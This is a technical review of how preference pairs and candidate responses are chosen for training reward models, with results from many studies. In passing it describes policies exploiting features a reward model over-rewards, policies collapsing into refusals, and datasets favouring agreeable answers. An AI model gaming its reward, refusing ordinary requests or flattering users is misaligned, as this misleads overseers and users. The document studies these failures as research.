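A few wrong labels can have a large effect late in training. Once a reward model scores the better response 4 points higher, a wrong label gives the pair a weight of 0.98, compared with 0.018 for a right one. Wrong labels on 2% of such pairs would outweigh the right labels on the other 98%.

Gao and colleagues doubt that label noise is the main cause. They flipped the labels on the most difficult 40% of pairs, and the policy did no better. That result shows only that most of those labels were right. If 30% had been wrong, flipping every label would have left 70% wrong. Difficult pairs also did more harm on UltraFeedback, which is known to contain mislabelled pairs, than on a smaller dataset with cleaner labels.

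The oracle experiments are stronger evidence that noise is not the full explanation. They were designed to separate difficulty from other factors, and easy pairs still did better. The results of Qi and colleagues also count against noise as the full explanation. Their method starts with the pairs whose labels a DPO model would reverse. It should therefore select many labeling errors, yet it beat random selection.

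### Model capacity

A small model may be unable to represent the distinction that makes one response in a hard pair better than the other. Gao and colleagues tested this with Qwen-2.5 models of three sizes, adding pairs in order of difficulty. The share of the data that gave the best results rose from 64% for the model with 3 billion parameters to 81% for the one with 14 billion. The oracle experiments are consistent with this, since easy pairs had a larger advantage for small models. *Towards Understanding Valuable Preference Data for Large Language Model Alignment* also argues that data selection has to be adapted to the model being trained.

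However, model capacity doesn't explain why the studies conflict. With a reward model of only 2 billion parameters, Qi and colleagues found that selecting pairs with small margins worked better than random selection. Their policy had 8 billion parameters, about the same as the models that did best on the easiest half of UltraFeedback in Gao and colleagues' experiments.

### Whether the test pairs are easy too

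Training on easy pairs may look good because the test also rewards recognizing broad differences in quality. RewardBench's Chat-Hard category offers a partial check, because it contains trick questions and closely matched responses. Qi and colleagues' comparison included Gao and colleagues' selection rule, also limited to 10% of the pairs. The table shows the reward models' accuracy.

| Training data | Chat-Hard: smallest margins | Lowest loss | All pairs | Reasoning: smallest margins | Lowest loss | All pairs |
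|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SHP | 63.4% | 55.9% | 60.4% | 55.3% | 55.1% | 56.2% |
| Skywork | 77.9% | 69.3% | 68.9% | 61.4% | 63.3% | 83.5% |
| UltraFeedback | 64.3% | 62.2% | 60.3% | 69.0% | 67.0% | 70.6% |
| RLHFlow | 71.0% | 70.9% | 71.3% | 69.9% | 69.6% | 77.2% |

On Chat-Hard, training on small-margin pairs clearly beat training on easy pairs for two datasets, and beat training on the full dataset for three. This fits the idea that hard training pairs help with hard test pairs. On reasoning, the two selections scored about the same, and both did worse than the full dataset. The largest loss was on Skywork, where a random 10% of the pairs also reached only 63.4%, so the shortage of data mattered more than the difficulty of the pairs.

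NormBT had the reverse effect, improving reasoning while changing Chat-Hard by less than 0.6 points. There is evidently more than one kind of "hard" test pair, and a method that helps with misleading answers may not help with small errors in code. AlpacaEval, which most of the DPO studies used, can't separate these cases because a judge compares whole answers.

### Different meanings of "easy"

The studies also measure margins differently. An oracle's margin measures how much two responses differ in quality, while an implicit margin measures how well a particular model already separates them. A pair can have a large difference in quality that the model in training hasn't yet learned. Such a pair is easy by the oracle's margin and hard by the model's, so it can fit both the advice to choose large margins and the advice to choose small ones.

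Huang, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Larger or Smaller Reward Margins to Select Preferences for Alignment?*, built on this idea with a measure that subtracts the current policy's absolute implicit margin from an external reward model's absolute margin. For policies based on Llama-3-8B and Gemma-2-9B, selecting the 40% of pairs with the highest values gave better results than selecting by either margin alone.

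The absolute values matter when the external reward model is wrong. In one pair, it scored an incorrect answer 6.2 points higher than the correct one, while the policy scored the correct one 5.5 points higher. Subtracting the signed margins gives 11.7, nearly seven times the dataset's average, so the mislabelled pair would look extremely useful. The difference between the absolute margins is 0.7, which is below average.

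This distinction reconciles several of the results, but it does not reconcile those of Gao and colleagues with those of Qi and colleagues. Both groups scored labelled pairs with a DPO model, and the DPO loss always falls as the signed margin rises. If they had used the same model, the small-margin pairs that Qi and colleagues keep would be the high-loss pairs that Gao and colleagues discard. But Gao and colleagues trained their model on the other half of the same dataset, so a high loss marks a pair that goes against the dataset's patterns. Qi and colleagues used an already trained model from elsewhere, so a small margin may mark a preference that is common in the dataset but new to that model.

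The studies also used different shares of the data. Gao and colleagues had recommended keeping 50% of UltraFeedback, while Qi and colleagues compared 10% selections, and at 10% the easiest pairs may repeat the same few contrasts. In Qi and colleagues' DPO tests on UltraFeedback, Gao and colleagues' rule reached 16.7%, below the 17.5% for random pairs. Because the shares differed, this comparison doesn't refute Gao and colleagues' result.

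Some work uses "hard" to describe the prompt rather than the pair. *Hard Examples Are All You Need* reports that GRPO produced the largest gains when trained on the prompts where the base model did worst. A hard prompt can still yield an easy pair if one answer is right and the other is plainly wrong.

### Choosing pairs before anyone labels them

In active selection, a developer uses the current reward model to decide which pairs to send to a judge. In *Reviving The Classics*, Shen, Sun and Ton (2025) choose the batches that provide the most information about the weights of the reward model's final layer. This favours pairs whose representations differ in varied directions and whose outcome is uncertain. The paper compares a pair with a predictable outcome to a chess match between a world champion and a beginner, which provides little information about either player's ability. In tests of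 eight selection rules on two datasets and three language models, two rules based on this approach gave the strongest and most stable results.

The method in *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning* sends the judge pairs for which the model's estimates leave it unclear which response is better. For example, if a pair's margin probably lies between −0.3 and 0.4, a label could settle the order. Another label would add little to the ranking if the margin probably lies between 1 and 5, because its size is uncertain but its sign is not.

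A predicted margin near zero can mean that the model hasn't learned the relevant difference or that the responses really are equally good. Labels are valuable in the first case but nearly wasted in the second. If a judge labelled a single pair repeatedly, it would take about 67 labels to distinguish a true margin of 0.5 from a tie at two standard errors, and about 6,400 to distinguish a margin of 0.05. A reward model can also learn from related pairs, which lowers these numbers, but it gains little in practice from ordering two answers of almost identical quality.

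## Experiments on who writes the candidates

Developers can choose easy or hard pairs only from the responses they have already collected. Other experiments change who writes those responses, keep the rest of the training fixed, and compare the resulting reward models or policies.

### A weaker writer, a stronger writer and the policy itself

Aggarwal, Ghazvininejad and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning over mathematical objects*, trained a small policy, Qwen3-1.7B, on mathematics problems without giving it reference answers. A judge, Qwen3-32B, provided the rewards by writing out its reasoning and then marking a single answer correct or incorrect. The judge therefore served as a reward model, although it was not a Bradley-Terry model.

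To train the judge, the researchers sampled 16 answers per problem from the policy. A third model, GPT-OSS-120B, labelled each answer, and they kept a balanced set of 18,774. The judge earned a reward of 1 whenever its verdict matched the label. The researchers then repeated the procedure with answers from a weaker model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, and from a stronger one, Qwen3-8B. The table shows the policy's results on five mathematics competitions after training with each judge. The last column leaves out HMMT 2024.

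| Who wrote the judge's training answers | Five competitions | Without HMMT 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody (policy before any training) | 35.2% | 38.2% |
| Nobody (untrained judge) | 41.9% | 45.7% |
| Weaker model | 41.1% | 44.6% |
| Stronger model | 40.4% | 44.6% |
| The policy itself | 43.4% | 45.9% |

Each of the three trained judges improved at judging validation answers from the model that had written its training answers. Only the judge trained on the policy's own answers produced a better policy than the untrained judge did. The other two raised the policy's score by five to six points, but so did the untrained judge.

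Validation scores could not have shown the difference, because they partly measured how easy each model's mistakes were to spot. The weaker model's answers were the easiest to judge and the stronger model's were the hardest. Malik and colleagues had also found that a high benchmark score doesn't guarantee a good policy.

The advantage of on-policy answers is modest, however, and much of it comes from HMMT 2024, where the policy scored 33.3% with the on-policy judge and 23.6% to 26.9% with the other judges. Without that competition, the lead over the untrained judge shrinks from 1.5 points to 0.3, and the lead over the two off-policy judges shrinks to 1.3. Each score averages 16 answers per problem, which reduces sampling noise but doesn't show how much the results would vary between training runs.

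On-policy answers also didn't help a weak judge. When Qwen3-1.7B judged its own answers, training it on them lowered the policy's average from 38.8% to 37.8%. Answers containing the policy's own mistakes can be of little use if the judge can't recognise those mistakes.

### The same question for Bradley-Terry reward models

In *Chasing the Tail*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) ran a similar test on ordinary reward models. For each medical prompt, they drew two responses either from the policy, Qwen3-8B-Base, or from a much stronger model, Gemini 2.5 Pro. GPT-4.1 labeled the better response in each pair. Both responses in a pair came from the same model, so which model wrote a response could not predict the label.

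They fitted a reward model to each set and used it to train a policy. GPT-4.1 then compared the policy's answers with those of Qwen3-8B, a related but more fully trained model. They also scored the answers using HealthBench, a medical benchmark with criteria written by experts.

| Who wrote the pairs | Win rate | HealthBench score |
|---|---|---|
| The policy | 26.8% | 0.304 |
| The stronger model | 22.4% | 0.280 |
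| Both | 30.7% | 0.303 |

Responses from Gemini, the stronger model, gave the worst results on both measures. This may be because two Gemini answers seldom contain the mistakes that an untuned 8-billion-parameter model makes, so comparing them teaches the reward model little about how to score those mistakes.

Combining the two sets raised the win rate but not the HealthBench score. Zhang and colleagues infer that the added pairs taught the reward model superficial features that appeal to a language-model judge. But the combined set was also twice as large, and GPT-4.1 both labelled the training pairs and judged the final answers, so the larger set may instead have helped the reward model imitate GPT-4.1 more closely.

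The researchers point out that other developers have trained successful Bradley-Terry models on off-policy responses, using up to 20 million samples. Their own off-policy set had about 5,000 pairs, so the result applies best to specialised fields such as medicine, where data is scarce.

### Accuracy as the policy changes

On-policy candidates become outdated during reinforcement learning, because each round changes what the policy writes while the comparisons still cover only its earlier responses. *A Baseline Analysis of Reward Models' Ability To Accurately Analyze Foundation Models* (LeVine, Pikus and colleagues, 2023), an early study of such shifts, found that a reward model's performance depended more on how familiar the responses were than on how familiar the prompts were.

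*D2PO* (2024) tracked the problem during training by periodically sampling pairs from the current policy and checking whether a fixed reward model ordered them as the true reward did. The fixed model's accuracy fell in most settings, and at some points reached about 50%, no better than guessing. A reward model continually updated with newly labelled pairs from the policy was often more accurate.

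A reward model's accuracy on its original pool is therefore a poor guide to how well it will perform later. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) measures accuracy separately on the policy's outputs and on UltraFeedback's. It also measures how much the reward model's scores vary across the policy's outputs, since a policy learns slowly when all its outputs get about the same score.

Drift isn't always harmful. *Calibrated Decision Rewards* (2026) trained Qwen3-1.7B with a judge that returned the probability that an answer was correct, then compared those probabilities with an answer key for all 25,600 answers the policy wrote during training. The judge's expected calibration error, the average gap between the stated probability and the actual share of correct answers, was 0.074, compared with 0.141 for a more conventional judge built on the same model.

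Neither judge was calibrated on this policy's answers, yet the gap between reward and true accuracy stayed flat throughout training. The average reward also never rose above the policy's true accuracy, so the policy had not learned to get undeserved reward. Each answer was either right or wrong, and a standard of correctness may transfer to new writing more easily than a preference for one style of advice over another.

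### Reweighting old comparisons

New labels are expensive, so some researchers try to get more from the old ones. Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025), in *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, retrain the reward model on the original pairs but give each pair a weight in the loss:

weight = [π_now(chosen) · π_now(rejected)] / [π_start(chosen) · π_start(rejected)]

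Here π_start is the policy that generated the pairs, and π_now is the current policy. The weighted average equals, in expectation, the loss on new pairs generated by π_now.

Suppose the starting policy made 10% of its answers long, the current policy makes 60% long, and nothing else has changed. Pairs of two long answers made up 1% of the original data but would make up 36% of new data, so each gets a weight of 36. Pairs of two short answers get a weight of 0.2, and mixed pairs get 2.7. In a set of 10,000 pairs, the 100 pairs of two long answers account for more than a third of the loss. The weighted set is about as informative as 700 equally weighted pairs.

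Whole responses differ in far more than length, and their probability ratios can be enormous. In their language experiments, Ackermann and colleagues therefore flatten the weights by raising them to the power of 0.001. A pair that has become a million times more likely then gets a weight of only 1.014. This keeps a few pairs from dominating the loss, but it also removes nearly all of the correction.

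The method nevertheless outperformed ordinary training with PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm. The researchers trained policies to summarise Reddit posts, using a large reward model as a stand-in for human judges. After ordinary PPO training, Pythia 1B's summaries beat the reference summaries in 62.9% of comparisons, averaged over three runs. Retraining the reward model twice during training raised this to 73.6%. The full method also beat ordinary training with three other models on the same task and with two models on a chatbot task.

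Ackermann and colleagues also ran an experiment to separate the effects of the method's parts, with one run per version. After each retraining, the method restarts the value function, which helps PPO estimate how good an answer is, and measures the KL penalty from the current policy instead of the starting one.

| Version | Win rate |
|---|---|
| Ordinary PPO | 59.6% |
| PPO with a restarted value function | 60.0% |
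| PPO with a moved KL reference | 67.5% |
| Full method, reward model retrained once | 68.6% |
| Full method, reward model retrained twice | 71.7% |

Moving the reference accounts for 7.9 of the 12.1 points that the full method gained, without changing the reward model. Weakening the penalty in ordinary PPO also helped, but less than the full method did. In another test, win rates ranged from 70.0% to 74.3% as the exponent rose from 0.001 to 0.03, with no clear trend. If the weights were responsible for most of the remaining gain, their strength should have mattered more. The experiments are better evidence for retraining in stages than for this particular correction.

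As with DynaCF, the weights also can't supply a contrast that the original pairs lack.

### Adapting to responses without labels

Other methods use new responses from the policy without having people label them. *Fine-Tuning Language Models with Reward Learning on Policy* (2024) retrains the reward model on the policy's own samples. One version generates artificial preference labels for these samples, but such labels can repeat the old reward model's mistakes. When Ackermann and colleagues reimplemented that version, it did worse than ordinary PPO in three of four settings.

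*Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part II* (2024) instead uses the new samples to choose which old pairs to emphasise when training the reward model, favouring those that help it give clearly different scores to the policy's recent responses. Those scores may still be wrong, and the method cannot detect such errors without labels.

*Aligning LLMs with Domain Invariant Reward Models* (Wu and Choudhury, 2025) presents DIAL, a method that trains a reward model to represent old, labelled responses and new, unlabelled ones similarly. A second output of the network, called the critic, learns to distinguish the two groups by their representations. The network adjusts its representations to make this harder, while the usual Bradley-Terry loss keeps chosen and rejected responses apart. If this works, good new responses end up close to good old ones.

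The researchers tested DIAL under drift with XSTest, a set of prompts that all sound harmful but only some of which a model should refuse. After every round of PPO, they sampled responses from the policy and adapted the reward model to them. Across three runs, the policy improved faster than with a fixed reward model and did better on held-out prompts. Whether to answer or refuse is a fairly simple distinction, so this is a mild test.

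DIAL did less well when the responses being scored differed more from the training responses. In one test, a reward model trained on fragments of student arguments, 10 to 100 words long, scored whole essays of 200 to 600 words. Adapting the model to unlabelled essays raised its correlation with human scores from 0.52 to 0.58, compared with 0.86 from training on labelled essays.

Matching the two groups can also mislead the reward model if the policy has improved. Half the responses in a set of pairs are rejected, so if 90% of the policy's new answers are good, making them resemble the old responses as a group may push some good answers towards the rejected side. Wu and Choudhury acknowledge a related risk, that the network may align the two groups using a shortcut unrelated to quality.

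None of these experiments compares candidates from an early checkpoint, a late checkpoint and a mixture of the two while holding the number of pairs fixed. Such a test would help developers decide whether to keep old comparisons once new ones arrive. The drift results support adding recent responses, but they give no reason to discard early ones, which may be the only examples of mistakes the policy no longer makes but could make again.

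### Mixtures of models

Drawing candidates from several models should keep a reward model from depending on one model's habits. One baseline that Aggarwal and colleagues tested, a 7-billion-parameter reward model for mathematics, was trained on an especially varied pool of answers. In 2024 its developers sampled four answers per problem from each of 14 models, ranging from Llama 2 to Qwen 2.5, and marked them against reference answers.

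They then added 30,000 problems answered by three sizes of their own models, because they wanted to score those models' answers. They also added 2,000 multiple-choice problems with short answers, which they got by first showing models a few brief examples. These were meant to help the reward model score the terse answers that some benchmarks elicit.

The automatic marker sometimes rejected a correct answer because of its notation. To avoid such errors, the developers ranked the answers with an existing reward model, then drew the correct ones from the top of the ranking and the incorrect ones from the bottom. Their ablations measured how often the finished model picked a correct answer out of eight:

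| Recipe | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Full recipe | 67.4% |
| Random answers instead of ranked ones | 67.1% |
| Pairwise instead of listwise Bradley-Terry loss | 67.3% |
| A different mathematics model as the starting point | 66.9% |

Each choice added half a point or less. The ablations never removed any of the 14 generators, the developers' own models or the short answers, so they don't show whether variety caused the good overall result. Even with this variety, training with the reward model improved an unrelated policy only slightly, raising Qwen3-1.7B's competition average from 35.2% to 36.1%. The reward model's small size and its inability to reason before scoring may explain much of the difference between its result and that of the 32-billion-parameter judge.

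### Learning from excellent responses

As a policy improves, its reward model increasingly has to choose between good answers. Zhang and colleagues work out how much errors at each level of quality matter. In their simplified model, the starting policy's responses have true qualities spread evenly from 0 to 1, and the reward model's scores have the same distribution but may be in the wrong order. The trained policy's win rate over its starting version is then

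∫ q(u) · e^(u/β) du / [β · (e^(1/β) − 1)], with u running from 0 to 1

where q(u) is the true quality of a response with score u, and β is the price of moving away from the starting policy. The factor e^(u/β) makes high scores count far more than low ones. At β = 0.1, the trained policy draws 63% of its answers from the tenth with the highest scores.

With perfect scores, the win rate at this β is 90%. Reversing the order of the worse half of the responses leaves it at 89.8%, while reversing the better half cuts it to about 60%. A reward model can therefore misrank the worse half of all responses while barely reducing the win rate. The calculation assumes that the policy has some chance of writing excellent answers and that the reward model never scores a bad answer as excellent.

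A weak policy seldom writes excellent answers, and Zhang and colleagues had found in their own test that a Bradley-Terry model learned little of use from a stronger model's answers. They therefore turned to rubrics. A rubric lists weighted yes-or-no criteria for one prompt, such as whether the response names the correct diagnosis. A language model checks which criteria a response meets, and the reward is the combined weight of those criteria divided by the total weight.

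To refine a rubric, GPT-4.1 reads the two highest-scoring candidates and adds criteria that separate them. In one example, two answers diagnosed a dangerous blood clot behind the eye, and each scored 18 out of 20. One also called for an urgent scan to confirm the diagnosis. A new criterion rewarded this and, with other revisions, changed the scores to 25 and 22 out of 27.

The researchers varied which models wrote the candidates. "Good" candidates came from Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, "great" candidates from Gemini 2.5 Pro, and the varied set from 16 leading models. The middle columns show how often the rubric agreed with GPT-4.1 about which of two responses was better, and the last column shows the win rate of a policy trained on medical prompts.

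| Candidates used to refine the rubric | Agreement, high-quality pairs | Agreement, low-quality pairs | Policy's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 40.3% | 66.2% | 21.7% |
| One good pair | 42.2% | 67.9% | 22.4% |
| One great pair | 45.8% | 66.7% | 26.5% |
| Four great pairs | 49.2% | 68.9% | 31.4% |
| Four great pairs, varied models | 47.9% | 69.8% | 34.4% |

The candidates mostly improved the rubric for responses close to their own quality. Four great pairs raised agreement by 8.9 points on high-quality responses and by 2.7 on low-quality ones. Among single pairs, the great pair helped more with high-quality responses and the good pair helped more with low-quality ones.

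Agreement below 50% doesn't mean the rubrics did worse than guessing, because the researchers counted ties as errors. Counting them this way also makes it unclear how much of the gain came from better judgment, since a longer rubric produces fewer ties and even an arbitrary new criterion would break some of them correctly. The better policies and the rise in the HealthBench score, from 0.300 without refinement to 0.351 with varied candidates, suggest that the criteria did more than break ties by chance.

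Varied candidates improved the policy in every domain tested, though by only 0.4 to 1.0 points outside medicine. This comparison tests model diversity more directly than the mathematics ablations do, because the number of pairs stayed at four. On high-quality pairs, however, agreement was slightly lower with varied candidates, though with 1,000 prompts the difference is small enough to be chance.

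These results apply to rubric-based rewards, not to Bradley-Terry models. A rubric lists in words which differences count, so Gemini's habits of phrasing affect the reward only if GPT-4.1 writes a criterion about them. A Bradley-Terry model can use any feature that predicts the labels. On the same medical prompts, using Gemini's answers to train a Bradley-Terry model lowered the win rate, while using them to refine a rubric raised it.

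### Candidates written by people

Few controlled experiments compare human-written candidates with model-written ones. Datasets of human-written candidates usually also differ from model-written datasets in their prompts and labels, as SHP did in the four-dataset comparison by Pukdee and colleagues.

One of Wu and Choudhury's experiments comes close to a controlled test, although they designed it for another purpose. They had a language model, Gemma-2-9B, rewrite Reddit answers from SHP in formal prose, and kept the questions and preference labels the same. They trained reward models on the originals, the rewrites or both, and tested them on 1,000 pairs of original comments from each forum.

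| Forum | Trained on rewrites | Trained on originals | Trained on both |
|---|---|---|---|
| legaladvice | 71% | 77% | 78% |
| askscience | 63% | 67% | 69% |
| explainlikeimfive | 67% | 74% | 73% |

Training on the rewrites lowered scores by 4 to 7 points. Using DIAL to adapt to the original comments, without their labels, recovered 2 to 5 of those points. Each rewritten pair kept its original label, so the drop probably comes from the change in wording. But a rewrite can remove something readers had voted for, such as a joke or a blunt tone, which would make the old label wrong for the new text.

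The test pairs were all human-written, so the experiment doesn't show that human candidates are better in general. A chatbot's reward model has to score model-written text, so the same logic would favour training it on model-written candidates. Rewriting a person's answer also doesn't produce the mistakes a model would make if it answered the question itself.

Pairing a human-written response with a model-written one is riskier. Each mathematics pair in RewardBench contains a correct solution written by a person and a wrong one written by GPT-4, and the human solutions tend to be shorter. Training on pairs like these could teach a reward model to prefer shorter solutions whether or not they are correct.

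### The case for source-labelled pairs

The log-density-ratio result suggests that source labels teach a reward model to tell two generators apart. Yet marking the stronger generator's answer as chosen sometimes works well, even when both generators are weak. *The Delta Learning Hypothesis* (2025) argues that this works because a model can learn from the difference in quality between two responses, even if both are worse than its own.

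In the paper's simplest experiment, the researchers used DPO to train Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct on pairs of responses with different numbers of bold section headings. The model learned to write more sections even when the responses in the pairs fell short of the target. Training it to imitate the chosen responses could not use the difference between the responses in a pair this way. The paper also analyses the effect mathematically for logistic regression.

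The density ratio shows when this should work. Suppose one weak generator's answers are correct 60% of the time and long 60% of the time, and a second's are correct 40% of the time and long 50%. Length and correctness are independent, as in the earlier example. With source labels, the ideal score rises by 0.81 for being correct and by 0.41 for being long, so every correct answer outranks every wrong one. Length counted for more than correctness in the earlier example, which had a far stronger generator.

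A pair of generators works better when the two differ more in quality than in habit, so two sizes of the same model, trained on the same data, are a better choice than two unrelated models. A developer who chose by held-out accuracy would make the opposite choice. The best possible reward model for the two weak generators orders only 62% of held-out pairs as labelled, compared with 95% in the earlier example, because the weak generators' answers are much harder to tell apart.

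*Decomposing the Delta* (2026) tested the hypothesis on mathematical reasoning with two sets of preference pairs. In the first, DeepSeek-R1, a strong reasoning model, wrote the answers, and an automatic checker decided which were correct. The second paired answers from a 7-billion-parameter model with answers from a 3-billion-parameter model and always marked the larger model's answer as chosen. DPO on either set improved the starting model by a similar amount, although the second set came from much weaker models and its labels were not checked.

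Both papers train policies, and preference data that is good enough to train a policy may not be good enough to train a reward model. DPO needs pairs that move the policy in a useful direction, and the developer can stop once the results are good. A separate reward model has to score whatever the policy writes next, and optimising against it will keep increasing any feature it rewards. In the bold-section experiment, the model readily extended a difference between paired responses beyond the examples it had seen, which is helpful when the difference is correctness and harmful when it is length or formatting.

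## Survey evidence on values missing from the pool

Drawing candidates from several models widens the pool only if the models write different kinds of answers. When a user writes "I'm struggling with a loss," one person may want a reply that draws on religious faith and another may want a secular one. If every model writes the secular reply, the labels can't show who would have preferred the religious one. Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2026), in *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, looked for such gaps by giving the same everyday prompts to 15,000 people and 21 language models.

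### A survey of preferred answers

The survey uses two dimensions of values that Ronald Inglehart and Christian Welzel derived from the World Values Survey, a long-running international study. One runs from traditional values, which stress religion, family ties and deference to authority, to secular-rational values, which stress reason and openness to social change. The other runs from survival values, which put economic and physical security first, to self-expression values, which prioritize individual autonomy, diversity and a say in public decisions.

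The polling company YouGov recruited nationally representative samples of 3,000 people each in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. Each person saw 20 of 60 prompts, such as a request for productivity tips or a wedding toast, and chose one of four short answers. Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct wrote all four, one of which was its default answer. For the other three, the researchers prompted the model to vary its values, then hand-picked one answer from each end of a dimension and one balanced answer. The answers varied along one of the two Inglehart-Welzel dimensions for about 70% of the prompts, and in their views on gender roles or individualism for the rest.

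A secular-rational or self-expression choice scored 1, a balanced choice 0.5, and a traditional or survival choice 0. Each person's score on a dimension was the average over their choices. In every country the scores clustered around the balanced position but spread widely in all directions. The five countries' distributions looked much alike, so most of the variation was within countries.

### What the 41% figure measures

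The models answered the same prompts freely, and a judge based on GPT-4o placed each answer relative to the balanced one. In English, nearly all the models' average scores fell in the secular-rational and self-expression corner. Zhang and colleagues took the lowest model score on each dimension and found that 41% of people scored at least that high on both. This figure measures how far two sets of average scores overlap, not the share of the models' answers that people liked.

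People chose the default answer 35% of the time in India and 61% in the United States, compared with 25% for random picking. The main analysis drops these choices because the default usually leaned the same way as the models, which gave that side two of the four options. Including them shifts the human scores towards self-expression, but many people in each country still lean towards survival values, and the spread between traditional and secular-rational values stays balanced.

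Dropping the default choices leaves little data per person. If the prompts were split evenly between the two dimensions, an American participant made about three choices that counted toward each. Someone who picked randomly among the three curated answers would score one third or lower on a dimension 37% of the time, so part of the measured spread is probably noise.

The comparison also gave people and models different tasks, since people chose from a menu that always included both ends of a dimension while the models wrote their own answers. People asked to write productivity tips might rarely express traditional values either. These problems make 41% a rough estimate of how many people the models fail to represent, but they don't affect the study's evidence about which candidates a developer gets by sampling.

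### Why more samples and more models add little

When the researchers sampled four answers from one model at a temperature of 1, an average across models of only 15% of the sets contained a traditional answer and 30% contained a survival-oriented one. Raising the temperature from zero did not steadily widen the range of values, since a model can give the same advice in different words.

Sampling more answers would be an inefficient solution. If every prompt were equally likely to produce a traditional answer, and 15% of four-answer sets included one, about 4% of answers would be traditional. A developer would then need about 23 samples per prompt for a 60% chance of getting at least one. The number is higher if some prompts almost never produce a traditional answer.

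Changing the language had more effect. The models' answers were less one-sided in French, Italian and Portuguese, and some models' answers in Hindi moved towards traditional and survival values. When asked for an introduction to a paper on Wikipedia, Llama 3.1 8B emphasised inclusivity and civic engagement in English, and free access and saving time in Hindi.

Adding models to the pool doesn't add much variety if they all favor similar answers. Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Hivemind*, found a similar lack of variety in areas other than values. They had 25 models each answer 100 open-ended prompts 50 times, then compared the answers' embeddings, which are numerical representations of their meaning. The average similarity between answers from two different models ranged from 0.71 to 0.82.

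Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) object in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* that answers to the same prompt score as similar on this measure even when their ideas differ. Between 20% and 32% of pairs with different ideas exceeded 0.8, the threshold Jiang and colleagues used. The original study's pairs exceeded it two to three times as often, so some convergence remains, but there is still no matched set of human answers to compare it with. Schaeffer and colleagues also found that changing the prompt reliably made the answers more diverse.

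### Asking one model for different values

Zhang and colleagues' remedy is to prompt one model to write four responses at once that "represent diverse values", without specifying which values. They call this negatively correlated sampling, because including one kind of answer makes a similar one less likely in the same set. The method raised the share of sets with a traditional answer from 15% to 60%, and the share with a survival-oriented answer from 30% to 53%.

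The effect also appeared outside these two dimensions. For the prompt "I'm procrastinating, can we chat?", four ordinary samples from GPT-4o all began "Of course!" and asked what was on the user's mind. The diverse set included an offer to talk through the task, a suggestion to work on it for just five minutes, and a defence of slowing down.

To find out whether wider sets teach a model more, the researchers turned to PRISM, a dataset in which 1,500 people from 75 countries talked with language models and chose between their responses. They kept the opening prompts and prepared three versions of the candidates:

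- ordinary samples from Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct
- PRISM's original responses, which came from 21 models
- negatively correlated samples from Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct

For each of the four values, a GPT-4o judge picked the candidate that best expressed it. The researchers then adapted two Llama models in four ways: placing ten chosen answers in the prompt, fine-tuning the model to imitate the chosen answers, and following that fine-tuning with either DPO or GRPO. The same judge compared each adapted model's answers with the original model's. The table shows the win rates after DPO for the smaller, 8-billion-parameter model.

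| Target value | One model, ordinary samples | 21 models, ordinary samples | One model, diverse sets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Secular-rational | 52.8% | 52.7% | 70.1% |
| Traditional | 48.9% | 56.3% | 81.2% |
| Self-expression | 67.6% | 63.2% | 95.8% |
| Survival | 50.9% | 61.6% | 80.8% |

Zhang and colleagues summarise the win rates for the three fine-tuning methods as close to chance with ordinary samples and around 70% to 90% with diverse sets, but the full results are more mixed. For secular-rational values, the diverse sets gave only 55% to 70%. The 21-model mixture gave win rates above chance for survival values (60% to 65%) and traditional values (53% to 59%). The method that placed examples in the prompt gained less from diverse sets. With that method, the smaller model's win rate for survival values was 43% with diverse sets and 49% with the 21-model mixture.

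Ties probably explain much of the failure with ordinary samples. When several candidates expressed the target value equally well, the researchers picked one arbitrarily, so a set of four similar answers produced nearly random labels.

### How far the experiment applies to reward models

None of the four methods fits a separate reward model. DPO comes closest, because it uses the Bradley-Terry loss and its settings were nearly the same for all three versions of the data.

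The GRPO results are less relevant because the judge supplied the rewards and could recognise the target value whatever the dataset contained. The researchers also used a stronger KL penalty with most of the ordinary sets, to stop policies from collapsing into refusals or answering "no" to almost everything. This may account for some of the gap.

Using the same judge for labels and evaluation is a reasonable way to test whether a model can learn that judge's preferences, but it is weaker evidence that people would recognise the values in the adapted models' answers. The judge's accuracy on 120 hand-labelled comparisons was 86% for the traditional dimension and 78% for the survival dimension.

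A model that has to express diverse values may also exaggerate them, for instance by turning mildly traditional advice into a lecture on tradition. The judge could then favour a policy that copies the exaggeration. A reward model trained on such pairs might recognise strong statements of a value but miss the milder forms found in ordinary advice. The experiment doesn't test for this. Zhang and colleagues also acknowledge that it shows the benefit only for the two Inglehart-Welzel dimensions.

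### The Community Alignment dataset

The researchers used the same method to build Community Alignment, a public dataset of 233,319 comparisons by 3,603 annotators in the five survey countries. Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct wrote all the candidates. Annotators saw three diverse responses and a default one in the first turn of each conversation, and four diverse responses in later turns. In PRISM, by contrast, the candidates after the first turn all came from the model the person had just preferred.

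About two-thirds of the comparisons are in languages other than English. At least ten people judged the same responses to each of 2,582 prompts, so researchers can study where they disagree. The median annotator completed 26 conversations, compared with six in PRISM. The number of conversations per person matters for reward models that adapt to individual users, which researchers still train on PRISM. *One Adapts to Any* (2026), for example, used data from 1,287 PRISM participants, who averaged six conversations each.

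The annotators are less representative than the survey participants. All of them had to know some English, and 77% of those in the United States had completed post-secondary education. The researchers provide subsets balanced by age, gender and ethnicity, but not by education.

Diversity in values doesn't guarantee diversity in other respects. In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) graded how strongly responses agreed with the user in three datasets, including Chatbot Arena, a site where users vote between models' answers. The last column of the table is the share of pairs in which the chosen response was more agreeable than the rejected one, minus the share in which it was less agreeable.

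| Dataset | Pairs tied on agreeableness | Preference for the more agreeable response |
|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 39.6% | +10.6 points |
| Chatbot Arena | 51.8% | +8.6 points |
| Community Alignment | 69.8% | +1.5 points |

A reward model trained on Community Alignment should therefore learn less of a preference for agreeable answers. But with so many ties, the dataset also contains fewer pairs that could teach the model when agreement is wrong. Bhattacharjee and colleagues suggest that the annotators' instructions and roles may explain the differences. The way each dataset's candidates were generated may matter too, and the comparison can't separate these causes.

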